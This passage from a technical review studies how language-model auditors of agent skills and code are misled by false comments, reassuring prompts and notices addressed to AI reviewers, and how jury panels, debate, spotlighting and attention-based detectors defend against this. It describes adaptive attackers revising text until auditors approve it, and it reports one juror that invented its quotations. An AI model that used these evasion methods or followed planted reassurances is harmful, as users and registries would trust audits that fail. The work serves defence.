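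Giving models static-analysis findings produced the highest detection rate, 96.9%, and recovered 47% of the vulnerabilities they had missed. The setup favoured this defence because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static tools could detect every vulnerability in the set. Static rules are much less reliable on skills, where the harmful step may be a sentence in English.

The first row may not be a fair baseline either. Warnings about suspicious comments recovered none of the missed vulnerabilities, yet the overall rate with warnings is 2.6 points higher than with no defence. The defence figures probably include the 30 easier programs with elaborate comments, which would raise each figure by about two points.

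A test on skills gives this approach some independent support. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 0.68 on malicious skills from real registries when given structured evidence about a skill's behaviour along with its files, and 0.47 without that evidence. F1 combines precision and detection into a single number with a maximum of 1.

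Removing the comments lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93.0% to 89.0% and Sonar Pro's from 92.0% to 91.0%, while Claude and GPT-5.2 improved. Thornton concludes that weaker models lose helpful context. This is plausible, but DeepSeek also scored 89.0% on the original programs without comments, and its four-point gain with comments wasn't statistically significant. The defence tests didn't include the three weakest models.

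Changing the prompt also had some effect. The commercial models newly missed 14 vulnerabilities under the standard prompt, 10 when told to trace data through the program step by step, and 4 when told to treat all comments as untrusted.

### When the prompt says the code is safe

*Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects. The study used 250 pairs of files from open-source projects. Each pair consisted of a file with a known vulnerability and its patched version, though three of the vulnerable files were empty placeholders. The prompt was either neutral or suggested, weakly or strongly, that the code had a bug or that it had none. When the prompt said the code was free of bugs, the detection rates of GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by between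 16 and 93 percentage points.

This experiment changed p, the operator's instructions, in the formula v = M(p, c, t). A skill's author normally controls only c and t. Models are trained to give the operator's words more weight than text in a file, so the 93-point drop doesn't show how large a drop a comment in a skill could cause.

The models also flagged most files even under the neutral prompt. In an October 2026 revision of the study, which added Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five of the six models flagged at least 88% of the patched files under that prompt, and Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 68.4%. About a quarter of the 240 alarms that the researchers checked by hand pointed to other real bugs. Still, when a model flags nearly every file, a high detection rate is weak evidence that it can recognise the vulnerability.

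The models' explanations support this reading. When the prompt strongly asserted that the code was safe, the share of detections with a correct explanation rose from 42.4% to 58.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 54.0% to 61.5% for Opus 4.5. The flags that disappeared had therefore named the wrong problem more often than those that remained. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell by only 6.9 points.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, reached a similar conclusion with eight models. They kept the code fixed and varied the wording of the task, the result of a supposed earlier analysis, and the author's reputation. The average gap between reassuring and alarming versions was 33.2% for the wording, 23.5% for the earlier result and 18.4% for the reputation. Precision barely changed, so the context made models more or less likely to flag code but no better at telling vulnerable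 code from safe code. Context affected the detection of flaws that require reasoning 1.3 to 2 times as much as it affected the detection of flaws with a recognisable pattern. The researchers limited each explanation to ten words, which may have left the models less room to reason.

Auditing software can produce the same effect by accident. If it gives the model information that another scanner found nothing, or that the publisher is well known, the model may become less likely to flag the skill.

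#### What removing the context achieved

Mitropoulos and colleagues also tested false explanations that an outsider could put in the messages accompanying a proposed code change. In the first version of the study, telling GitHub Copilot to ignore these messages restored every detection it had lost. For Claude Code working as an autonomous reviewer, giving that instruction and also removing the messages restored 94%.

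The October version, which tested Claude Code and the review product CodeRabbit, more clearly separates the effect of the change's description from that of the other text. Removing the description restored detection in 16 of 32 affected cases. Removing the other messages and the code comments as well restored 12 more. The reviewers had also approved the remaining four changes when the accompanying text was bland, so those approvals didn't depend on persuasive text.

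A registry can't simply copy this defence. Deleting the description of a proposed code change doesn't change the program, but much of a skill's text is instructions that the user's agent will follow.

### Why the results differ

Attackers succeed much more often when they can revise their text. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found that an adaptive attacker got past four vulnerability detectors in more than 90% of cases, far more often than a fixed comment did. Mitropoulos and colleagues similarly found that fixed templates gained almost nothing, while revised text eventually won approval for nearly every change. Repetition alone explains part of this. If each new wording had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who learns from each rejection can do better than that. A low success rate in a test with fixed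 comments therefore doesn't show that an auditor can withstand a persistent attacker.

Stronger models seem to resist fixed reassurances better, as the small drop for Opus 4.5 suggests. Thornton's results are less clear. The weaker models found far fewer vulnerabilities, but changing the comments caused them to lose no more overall than the stronger models did. The detectors in *ALIBI* ran on small or older models, so their failure rate may overstate the risk for current models. But Claude Code was a strong reviewer in early 2026 and revised text still defeated it, so a better model is probably not enough when the attacker can keep trying.

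#### Whether the model checks the claim

A false claim that the code contradicts should be the easiest kind to reject. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with 916 pairs of vulnerable and patched C and C++ functions and eleven model configurations. Each model received notes presented as the output of a static-analysis tool. Some notes described a missing safety check as present, and others described an existing check as missing. Liu and Gao compared both kinds with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of a false note from the effect of having notes at all.

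False assurances lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 75% to 64%. In a later test with seven new models, four showed significant drops of 13 to 19 points. False warnings did not significantly lower any model's accuracy. They raised DeepSeek Chat's accuracy on patched functions from 67% to 79%, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

DeepSeek Chat could have rejected most of the false assurances. During normal audits it disputed 28% of them and 80% of the false alarms. When the researchers asked it in a separate call to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Liu and Gao suggest that the model has a reason to search when it reads a warning and to stop when it reads an assurance. The models' answers fit this explanation, although the experiment doesn't prove it. Proving that a check is absent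 may also be somewhat harder than finding one that exists.

Instructions in the audit prompt did not reliably improve detection. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points on the first set of functions, but the gain on new functions was smaller and not significant. Checking the claims in a separate call and showing the auditor which ones the code contradicted worked better. In a test planned in advance on 300 new pairs, this method raised DeepSeek Chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the assurances were true. The gain for Qwen-Plus was 6 points and not significant.

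This method could be useful for skills because the separate call can also answer "unclear". Auditing software can then show the unclear claim to the user as an open question, whereas a model given a single prompt may let the claim influence its verdict without mentioning it. However, the separate call can't make an unverifiable claim checkable, and a careful reader could have refuted every false assurance in this experiment from the function itself.

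### From vulnerable code to malicious skills

All of these experiments with false comments and assurances use vulnerability detection as a stand-in for judging malicious skills. In both tasks, a model reads code and text and has to decide which to believe. But a vulnerability is usually a fact about how the code behaves, whereas the verdict on a skill often depends on whether someone would permit that behaviour. A comment can't make it safe for a program to build a database command from unchecked input. When a skill uploads documents, though, the code that does it may be clear, and the only question is whether the destination is legitimate.

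Thornton's encouraging result therefore probably applies best to blatant cases, such as a recipe skill that collects passwords from unrelated programs. It is less reliable for uploads or installations that have a plausible reason. In tests by Schmotz and colleagues, most auditors approved many of the injected skills once a policy allowed the action. The operator gave that permission, but a skill's author can write a similar statement in the documentation.

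Skills may be easier to judge than vulnerabilities in one respect. A wrong comment beside a vulnerability could be out of date, and it doesn't change whether the flaw exists. But if a skill's author says that nothing leaves the computer and the code uploads files, the contradiction is itself evidence of deception. Reviewers in the tests by Mitropoulos and colleagues sometimes rejected a change because its description claimed to add a protection that the code removed.

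Cloudflare's scripts were closer to malicious skills, because their authors intended the abuse, but the added notices openly addressed AI reviewers. The skills that Yang and colleagues studied contained ordinary-looking false explanations, but the team didn't test whether removing an explanation changed the verdict. A direct test would give an auditor the same malicious skills with and without a false explanation, and run each version several times to measure chance variation. It would also need harmless skills with true explanations of the same kind, since an auditor could resist every false claim by disbelieving all explanations.

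## Panels of jurors

A sentence that persuades one model may not persuade another, so some auditing systems show the same skill to several models, called jurors, and combine their verdicts. Detection rates in the tests by Schmotz and colleagues varied widely from model to model, so the choice of model matters a lot when an auditor uses only one. In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight models audit the 20 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. The models agreed on most of them but differed on a few borderline cases, and two models were more lenient than the rest.

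A panel helps only if its jurors make their mistakes on different skills.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three jurors each miss 10% of malicious skills, independently of one another. Under majority voting, the panel approves a malicious skill if at least two jurors miss it. All three miss it with probability 0.1³ = 0.1%, and exactly two miss it with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, so the panel misses 2.8% of malicious skills.

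The operator could instead require unanimous approval, so that one flag stops a skill. The panel then misses only the 0.1% that get past every juror, but it raises many more false alarms. If each juror flags 5% of harmless skills, majority voting stops 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7% of them, while requiring unanimous approval stops 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

If one malicious skill in five contains text that fools all three jurors, and the jurors judge the other malicious skills independently, the majority panel misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028, or about 22%, of the malicious skills. The last column of the table assumes a registry of 10,000 skills, 9,900 of them harmless.

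| Rule | Missed, independent jurors | Missed, one text in five fools all | False positive rate | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One juror | 10% | 28% | 5% | 495 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 22.2% | 0.7% | 72 |
| Unanimous approval by three | 0.1% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 1,412 |

Requiring unanimous approval gives the registry 1,340 extra false alarms and barely helps against text that fools every juror. It is most useful when at least one juror usually sees through the text. An operator can also have a person review only the skills that get a split vote, which limits the extra work.

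### SkillSieve

*SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a system that uses its jury on only a small share of skills. Static analysis first applies about 60 text patterns, looks for risky operations in the code, and checks whether a skill's name imitates one of the 100 most popular. Running on a $440 single-board computer, this stage processed 49,592 skills from an April 2026 copy of ClawHub in 31 minutes and passed 13.9% of them to the next stage.

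The model Kimi 2.5 then answers four separate questions about each remaining skill:

- Do the instructions match the stated purpose?
- Does the skill need the permissions it asks for?
- Does it conceal anything or try to get around safety rules?
- Do the scripts match SKILL.md?

Each answer is a risk score from 0 to 1. The system multiplies the scores by 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15 respectively and adds them up. A skill goes to the jury if the total is at least 0.4. Every weight is below 0.4, so no single answer can send a skill to the jury. For example, scripts that completely contradict SKILL.md add only 0.15 to the total.

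The jurors are GLM-5.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, three models from different developers. Each reads the skill and the findings from the earlier stages, then votes. A unanimous vote is final. If the jurors disagree, they read one another's evidence and vote again, and two votes for "malicious" are then enough to classify the skill as malicious. If two jurors vote "safe" and one votes "malicious", the system treats the skill as malicious until a person reviews it.

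Hou and Yang tested the system on 390 skills with human-reviewed labels, 55 of them malicious.

| Stages used | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 55 of 55 | 106 of 335 (31.6%) | 34.2% |
| With the four questions | 55 of 55 | 28 of 335 (8.4%) | 66.3% |
| With the jury | 52 of 55 (94.5%) | 5 of 335 (1.5%) | 91.2% |

The full system has an F1 score of 0.929 and costs an estimated $0.006 per skill on average. The jury helped mainly by clearing 23 of the 28 harmless skills that Kimi had flagged, but it also cleared three malicious ones. The system holds any skill on which the jurors remain split, so all three jurors must have agreed that those malicious skills were safe.

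The jurors disagreed on only seven of the 83 skills that reached them. The second vote was unanimous for three of the seven, and the other four went to human review. One of those four, grok-scraper, was malicious, and a simple majority vote would have released it. The other three were among the jury's five false alarms, so accurate human reviewers would leave only two.

These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Hou and Yang set the threshold for static analysis just below the lowest score of any malicious skill in the benchmark, so the first stage was guaranteed to miss none of them. In SkillVetBench's comparison, SkillSieve caught 81% of the malicious skills.

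The order of the stages also limits what the jury can do against persuasive text. If Kimi gives a skill a low score, the system approves it without sending it to the jury, so an attacker only needs to fool Kimi. The jury can clear skills that Kimi flagged by mistake, but it can't catch malicious skills that Kimi missed. Suppose Kimi misses 10% of malicious skills and the jury misses 2.8% of those it receives. The two stages together miss 1 − 0.9 × 0.972 = 12.5%, which is slightly worse than Kimi alone.

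To catch misses, the operator would have to show the jury some of the skills that the earlier stages cleared. The jury's models cost about 4 cents per skill, so sending them the whole archive would cost at least $2,000, compared with an estimated $297 for the staged system. A random sample would be cheaper and would at least let the operator estimate the miss rate.

### Verdicts that must quote their evidence

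A juror can also give the right kind of answer for an invented reason. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) reports on a panel of three small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, that had to quote the record. The panel read transcripts of two coding agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, and decided whether each agent had committed to running a harmful command planted in a skill file. It did not audit the skills themselves.

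A juror who answered yes had to quote at least one line of the transcript. Software searched the transcript for the quotation and discarded the verdict if it found neither the whole line nor any six consecutive words from it. This rule was necessary because in early runs one juror had invented the quotations behind most of its positive verdicts. Another rule overturned a yes if the quoted lines only showed the agent refusing. After the majority vote, the software also changed a no to a yes if the transcript contained a clear first-person commitment to run the command and no refusal. That correction affected 83 of the 5,629 completed runs.

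The panel was useful because its jurors differed so much. For Qwen Code, Llama answered yes in 94.8% of runs, Gemma in 72.3% and Mistral in 22.4%. The majority vote gave 71.6%. One of the researchers labelled a sample of transcripts without seeing the votes, which led to an estimate of 70.9%. On runs where the jurors disagreed, the majority matched the human label 93.6% of the time. The researcher also checked 20 unanimous verdicts and disagreed with one. When the team used a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, to settle the split votes, it agreed with the human labels less often than the small models' majority did.

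Yang, Fu and colleagues required a quotation only for a finding of harm, which prevents invented alarms. A skill auditor could use the same rule, but it would need to require a quotation for "safe" verdicts too. Otherwise, a juror who believed a false reassurance could vote "safe" without citing any evidence.

The code-review tool *ai-jury* lets models from several companies review a code change, debate and reach a verdict. It counts a reviewer as abstaining if the review names no file or symbol from the change, even if the reviewer wrote "approve". It also records why a reviewer abstained, for example because it refused or because it named a file that doesn't exist. By default, a run fails if models from fewer than two companies contributed a review, so a panel can't shrink to one reviewer unnoticed.

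Such checks show that a juror looked at something real, but not that the juror understood it. A juror could pass by accurately quoting a comment that says the company's security team approved an upload. A stricter rule for "safe" verdicts could require the juror to quote the code that makes the skill safe and to disregard the author's assurances. Even then, no quotation from the package can settle the unverifiable claims.

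### Why jurors make the same mistakes

The most obvious cause is that the jurors read the same material. If the software leaves out the script or the end of the file that contains the harmful step, no juror sees it. SkillSieve's jurors also all see the earlier stages' findings, so a mistaken explanation from Kimi reaches all three before they vote. If each juror voted once before seeing those findings, the explanation couldn't influence that first vote.

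Models also have similar training. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that accurate models do so more than weak ones. In one benchmark, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a case where shared errors made voting counterproductive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

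Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel contains. The formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. Three judges with the same correlation would be worth 1.68. The nine judges' majority was right on 72.0% of the items, against about 94% if they had erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

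In Kohli's main task, judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as the correct answer. Judges may disagree with that majority for defensible reasons, and their errors may be less correlated when they read code, as Kohli acknowledges. The result is best treated as a reason not to assume that judges' errors are independent, rather than as an estimate of the correlation among skill auditors.

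#### Different families

Choosing jurors from different families seems the natural remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation can have little effect. If two jurors miss malicious skills at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss the same skill is

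p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

An operator choosing a second juror should consider its accuracy before its maker. Using classifiers that read the internal activations of 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs within a model family and 0.26 for pairs across families. If two jurors each miss 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared misses from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving each juror's miss rate at a correlation of 0.36 reduces them to 2.0%. In practice, pairing across families lowered shared acceptance of false claims from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

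With three or more jurors, knowing the precise correlation between every pair isn't enough to predict how many malicious skills the panel will miss. Suppose each of three jurors misses 10 of 100 malicious skills, and every pair shares four misses. If all three jurors miss the same four skills, the panel misses four under either majority vote or unanimous approval. If each pair shares a different four, a majority vote misses 12 but unanimous approval misses none. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no vote can recover a case on which every model is wrong, and that pairwise correlations don't reveal how common such cases are. In Chen's data, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as a standard estimate from the correlations predicted. An operator therefore needs to measure the whole panel on labelled skills.

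A registry without labels can still detect some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite in separate calls. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models both do this, they share an error. An auditor could ask whether a skill sends data outside the computer and, separately, whether it keeps all data local. But a juror that fully accepts a false claim will answer both questions consistently, so the check would miss the cases that matter most here.

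#### The same prompt

Operators usually give every juror the same instructions. If those instructions tell jurors to trust a publisher's explanations, they will all be too trusting. Kohli found that rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the sampling temperature left the number of effective votes almost unchanged. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. But Kohli applied each variant to all nine judges at once, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when jurors have different prompts.

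Jurors could plausibly be given different jobs. One could read only the code, another could compare the description with the code, and a third could list the claims that can't be confirmed or refuted from the files. SkillSieve similarly divides the work into four questions, but a single model answers them all. Hiding the comments from a juror keeps them from misleading it, but a skill's instructions have to stay visible.

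### Whether debate corrects a false claim or spreads it

Debate lets jurors share the problems they have noticed, but also any false claims they have believed. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that models often abandoned a correct answer after reading another model's reasoning, and that debate could lower accuracy even when the stronger models were in the majority.

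In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of debate from the effect of having three votes. They gave a false passage to one, two or all three members of a panel, then compared debate with a majority vote among three copies of the same model that didn't communicate. The tasks covered common sense, factual questions and moral judgement.

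When only one member had read the passage, debate was never significantly better than voting. On the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed member sometimes persuaded the others, who would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed members, debate was better than voting by up to 24 points for two of the three models tested. For the third, Llama-3.3, debate was better on some tasks and about 7 points worse on another.

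The panel with three misinformed members is the closest to a skill audit, where every juror reads the same false comment. Debate helped that panel, but it scored 16 to 45 points below a single model that had not seen the passage. These losses are larger than a typical false comment would cause, because Becker and colleagues used only passages that two other models had judged misleading.

The outcome of a debate also depends on how it ends. In one version, the last speaker's answer became the group's answer. The other members adopted a misinformed member's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that member spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. An anonymous vote avoids giving the decision to the last speaker.

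Adding one sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three members had read the false passage and then voted. It did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy. Becker and colleagues suggest that the list came too late because the members had already stated their answers.

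Some evidence also favours debate. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that groups seldom overturned a wrong consensus, but that these reversals contributed more to accuracy than any other change of position. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an adversarial debate between AI systems than after hearing from a single AI adviser.

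SkillSieve starts a debate only when its jurors disagree, so a debate can't correct a wrong verdict they all share. The jurors may never have debated the three malicious skills it missed. An operator could instead assign one juror to argue that the skill is malicious, whatever that juror's own verdict, and ask the others to answer with evidence from the files. This would use more tokens. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, a debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for a vote.

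### Panels facing text aimed at the jurors

Most of these panels were tested on hard questions or false information rather than text written to control their verdict. Hou and Yang tested SkillSieve on 100 malicious skills disguised in five ways, and it caught all of them. The disguises hid or delayed the harmful step, and none included text addressed to the jurors. The skills in the study by Yang, Fu and colleagues targeted the coding agents whose transcripts the panel read.

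Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested panels this way in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using four tasks, including code review. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the verdict or moved the score by at least two points. The table compares the average for the five models tested separately with the results for mixed panels of five and seven models.

| Type of text | Five models, average | Panel of five | Panel of seven |
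|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 49.3% | 18.7% | 12.4% |
| Instruction after distracting words | 41.1% | 15.3% | 10.2% |
| Instruction blended into relevant text | 52.5% | 22.5% | 15.8% |
| Text revised by automated search | 58.6% | 26.8% | 19.3% |

Panels of models with the same architecture did worse than mixed panels. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same attack figures, also reports that panels drawn from one model family helped much less.

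But the improvement looks too large. If the automated search fools each of five jurors 58.6% of the time on average, it fools 2.93 of them per attempt. The majority is right only when at most two are fooled, so the panel must fail at least 31% of the time, however the failures are distributed, yet the reported figure is 26.8%. The panel may have had different members, since the paper names five models but reports a panel of seven. The search may also have tuned its text to one juror at a time, or the panel's median score may have moved less than individual scores did. The results support using mixed panels, but they don't reliably show how large the benefit is.

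The same study hints that jurors may not always share this weakness. Text that had worked on one model was no more likely than average to work on another, as one would expect if the failures were independent. Similarly, in Cloudflare's test, the same notices made some models flag fewer scripts and others flag more. In both cases, some jurors would probably have objected to text that fooled others. However, the models in Maloyan and Namiot's study are old, and neither experiment used skills.

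SkillSieve's code is public, so an adaptive attacker could run the same panel privately and revise a skill until every juror approves it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's *ALIBI* showed that such revision is effective against single detectors. A panel makes each version less likely to get through, but it doesn't limit how many versions the attacker can try.

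## Filtering the input and training the model

Another way to protect an auditor is to change the text before the model reads it, or to train the model to give outsiders' text less authority. Most of these methods come from work on agents that read emails and web pages. There, software can treat the user's request as trusted and everything else as data, so a command in the data is a likely attack. But a skill consists of commands that a stranger wrote for the agent to follow, so a filter that flags any instruction would flag every skill.

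In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) argue that this weakens three kinds of defence. Detectors react to a skill's ordinary commands as readily as to malicious ones. Training that teaches a model to ignore outside instructions has no clean examples to learn from. Designs that keep outside text away from the agent's planning can't handle text whose purpose is to direct the agent.

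An auditor can treat the whole package as data, which gives it an advantage over the user's agent here. But it still has to work out which of the package's many commands are harmful.

### Warnings and markers in the prompt

A warning adds a sentence or two to the operator's instructions, for example saying that all comments are untrusted. Warnings are easy to add, and in Thornton's tests such a prompt led to fewer newly missed vulnerabilities. But the skill itself is unchanged, so the model still reads the false claim and can use it in its reasoning.

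Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, marks text throughout the prompt so that the model can tell where it came from. The simplest form puts markers before and after the untrusted text. A stronger form inserts a special character between words, and a third encodes the whole text so that it looks nothing like the operator's instructions. In each case, the prompt explains the marking to the model.

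Markers at the start and end fail if the skill's author can forge them and add text that appears to come from the operator. sysdesign-wiki's summary of how Cloudflare built its AI code reviewer recommends that the software strip or escape any such markers in the outside text when it assembles the prompt. Marks between the words are harder to get around, because a forged operator message would contain them too, but they make code harder to read, particularly in a language such as Python, where spacing is part of the syntax. Encoding the outside text requires a model that can decode long passages without mistakes.

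Spotlighting mainly helps an auditor against text that imitates another speaker, like the fake user messages that Edelman and colleagues tested. It does little against a false comment that is openly from the skill's author.

### Normalising Unicode

Unicode normalisation converts different encodings of the same or similar characters into one standard form. For example, the NFKC form turns full-width Latin letters into ordinary ones, so a rule that searches for a word can find it written either way. NFKC occasionally changes the meaning of the text the auditor receives, as when it turns x² into x2.

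NFKC normalisation doesn't remove invisible tag characters or zero-width characters, and it doesn't replace a Cyrillic letter with the Latin letter it resembles. An operator needs separate rules for these, and the software should record whatever it changes. Normalisation also has no effect on lies written in ordinary letters, such as the string that Koi found on npm and the notices that Cloudflare found.

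### Whether to remove comments

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) recommends removing all comments before analysis and calls this "trivial but highly effective". Thornton advises against it, arguing that the model loses more in information than it gains in protection. Each source's own data provides little support for its position.

Cloudflare reports no test of removal, but its experiment implies roughly what one would find. The researchers had inserted the notices themselves, so deleting them would give back the original scripts and, apart from chance, the original detection rates. (Removing every comment would also delete the scripts' own comments, whose effect the experiment didn't measure.)

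| Case | Detection rate with notices | After removing them | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-frontier model 1, 20 notices | 67% | 90% | +23 |
| Average of seven models, 20 notices | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Average of seven models, 1,000 English notices | 75% | 68% | −7 |
| Non-frontier model 2, 1,000 English notices | 91% | 65% | −26 |

Removing the notices would protect the one model that they had badly misled, but it would also take away a useful clue from models that had recognised them as suspicious. Software can avoid that loss by reporting any text addressed to reviewers before deleting anything.

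The harm in Thornton's data is doubtful for a different reason. Removing the adversarial comments leaves the same code that the models had already read in the version without comments, so the removal test largely repeated an earlier one. DeepSeek Chat scored the same both times, but Sonar Pro scored about five points lower after removal and GPT-5.2 about three points higher. The figures don't cover exactly the same programs, which explains some of the difference. Even so, these changes on nearly identical input are about as large as the four-point loss that Thornton attributes to missing context. After removal, the models also found 17 of the 57 vulnerabilities they had missed with the adversarial comments in place. Together, the two experiments suggest that removing fixed comments has little effect on average.

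There is a stronger objection to stripping comments from skills. The user's agent may open a script and follow an instruction in one of its comments, so deleting the comments can hide part of an attack from the auditor. Stripping comments also leaves the prose in SKILL.md, where an author can make the same claims. Thornton's defence, which runs the auditor once with comments and once without, avoids the first problem at about double the cost. Cloudflare also suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones, since a reassuring name can influence a model just as a comment can.

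#### Removing only what the code can't confirm

A more selective filter uses a separate model to delete comments that the visible code cannot confirm. For example, it deletes a claim about an outside security review but keeps an explanation of what a function returns. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that, against an adaptive attacker, warnings in the prompt helped little and filtering out unverifiable comments helped most.

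On a skill, the same filter would delete too much. The auditor can't verify a claim that an upload goes to the user's own backup server, but needs it to understand what the skill is for. Moving such claims to a separate list of open questions would be safer than deleting them. The model that sorts the claims also reads the attacker's text, and if it wrongly marks a claim as confirmed, the auditor may trust that claim more than it would have without the sorting.

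### Detectors and sanitizers

An injection detector returns a score or a label for a text, while a sanitizer returns the text with the suspected injection removed. Attention Tracker, a detector published in 2025, uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the other tokens in its input as it processes each one. Some parts of a model attend mainly to the instruction it is following. If a document contains a competing instruction, their attention shifts, and the detector measures the shift.

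PISanitizer, also from 2025, uses a similar idea to remove injected instructions. It lets a model respond to whatever instructions a text contains, finds the tokens that drew the most attention, and deletes them before the main model reads the text. This may remove one planted sentence from an email, but if it worked perfectly on a skill, it would remove the skill's instructions.

Etteib and colleagues ran Attention Tracker on skills and measured an AUROC of 0.564. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious sample higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

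### Using attention to find the passage worth reading

Etteib's team also used the attention signal, but for the easier task of picking out passages that deserve a closer look. In their system, Locate-and-Judge, another model then decides whether those passages are malicious. The system assumes that an injected command must draw a model's attention in order to work, even if many legitimate commands do so too.

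The software splits a skill into passages along its headings, paragraphs, lists and code blocks. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reads the whole skill with a prompt that asks it to understand the instructions and never asks whether they are malicious. Each passage s then gets the score

score(s) = Σ Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the average attention that token i receives and the sum covers every token in the passage. (Because the values add up, long passages have an advantage over short ones.) The software keeps the five highest-scoring passages, and a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judges each of them with a little surrounding text. One score above the threshold is enough to flag the skill.

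In the laboratory test, 21 of 141 skills contained an injection. The injected passage ranked first in only 19% of those 21 skills, but it was in the top five in 86% and the top ten in 95%. Counting suspicious keywords ranked it first in 48% and in the top five in 86%. Including the top ten passages found no more injections with this method, because a passage without any keywords is never a candidate.

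The judge did not always flag a malicious passage, even when the system had selected it. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, the system flagged 11 of the 21 malicious skills with five passages and 12 with ten. The same judge flagged 10 when it scored every passage. These small differences don't show that selection improves detection, but they suggest that Etteib and colleagues could discard most of the text without much loss in detection.

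#### Results on real registries

The team then scanned 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh. For comparison, they had the same judge read each skill in full. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious, 82 of which were disguised as ordinary tools. The last row of the table is derived from the paper's counts of false alarms by method.

| Skills | Number | Flagged by Locate-and-Judge | Flagged after full reading |
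|---|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious | 49 | 41 (84%) | 44 (90%) |
| Disguised | 82 | 68 (83%) | 37 (45%) |
| All malicious | 131 | 109 (83%) | 81 (62%) |
| False alarms | 27 | 23 | 7 |

The gap on disguised skills is large, and cutting off long files can't explain much of it because the skills averaged under 2,000 tokens. Etteib and colleagues think that pages of harmless documentation dilute the judge's attention when it reads everything at once. Part of the gain may also come from giving the judge up to five chances per skill to raise an alarm, which would help explain the extra false alarms. Choosing passages by attention does seem to contribute, since the top three passages gave an F1 score about 0.08 higher than three random ones on a smaller reviewed sample.

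These percentages aren't true detection rates, because the 131 skills are only those that at least one of the two methods found. The team's reported precision of 83% excludes 121 skills on which the reviewers couldn't agree and 80 offensive security tools. If all the disputed skills were harmless, precision would fall to 47%. In a comparison with other scanners, Locate-and-Judge caught 62 of 65 malicious skills, while SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10, but the sample came from skills that the team's own methods had flagged.

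Locate-and-Judge sent the judge 660 tokens per skill instead of 1,878, which cut the estimated cost of the whole scan from $76 to $34. This saving is useful but well short of the order of magnitude stated in the paper's abstract.

The system's clearest weakness is short installation commands that the software fails to separate from the surrounding text. They account for 13 of the 22 malicious skills that only the full reading caught. The system also doesn't target scripts outside SKILL.md or skills that send the agent to install another skill. A command that influences a large agent may not always draw a tiny model's attention. And because the judge reads each passage with only a little context, it will see a reassurance beside the harmful step but may not see the skill's stated purpose.

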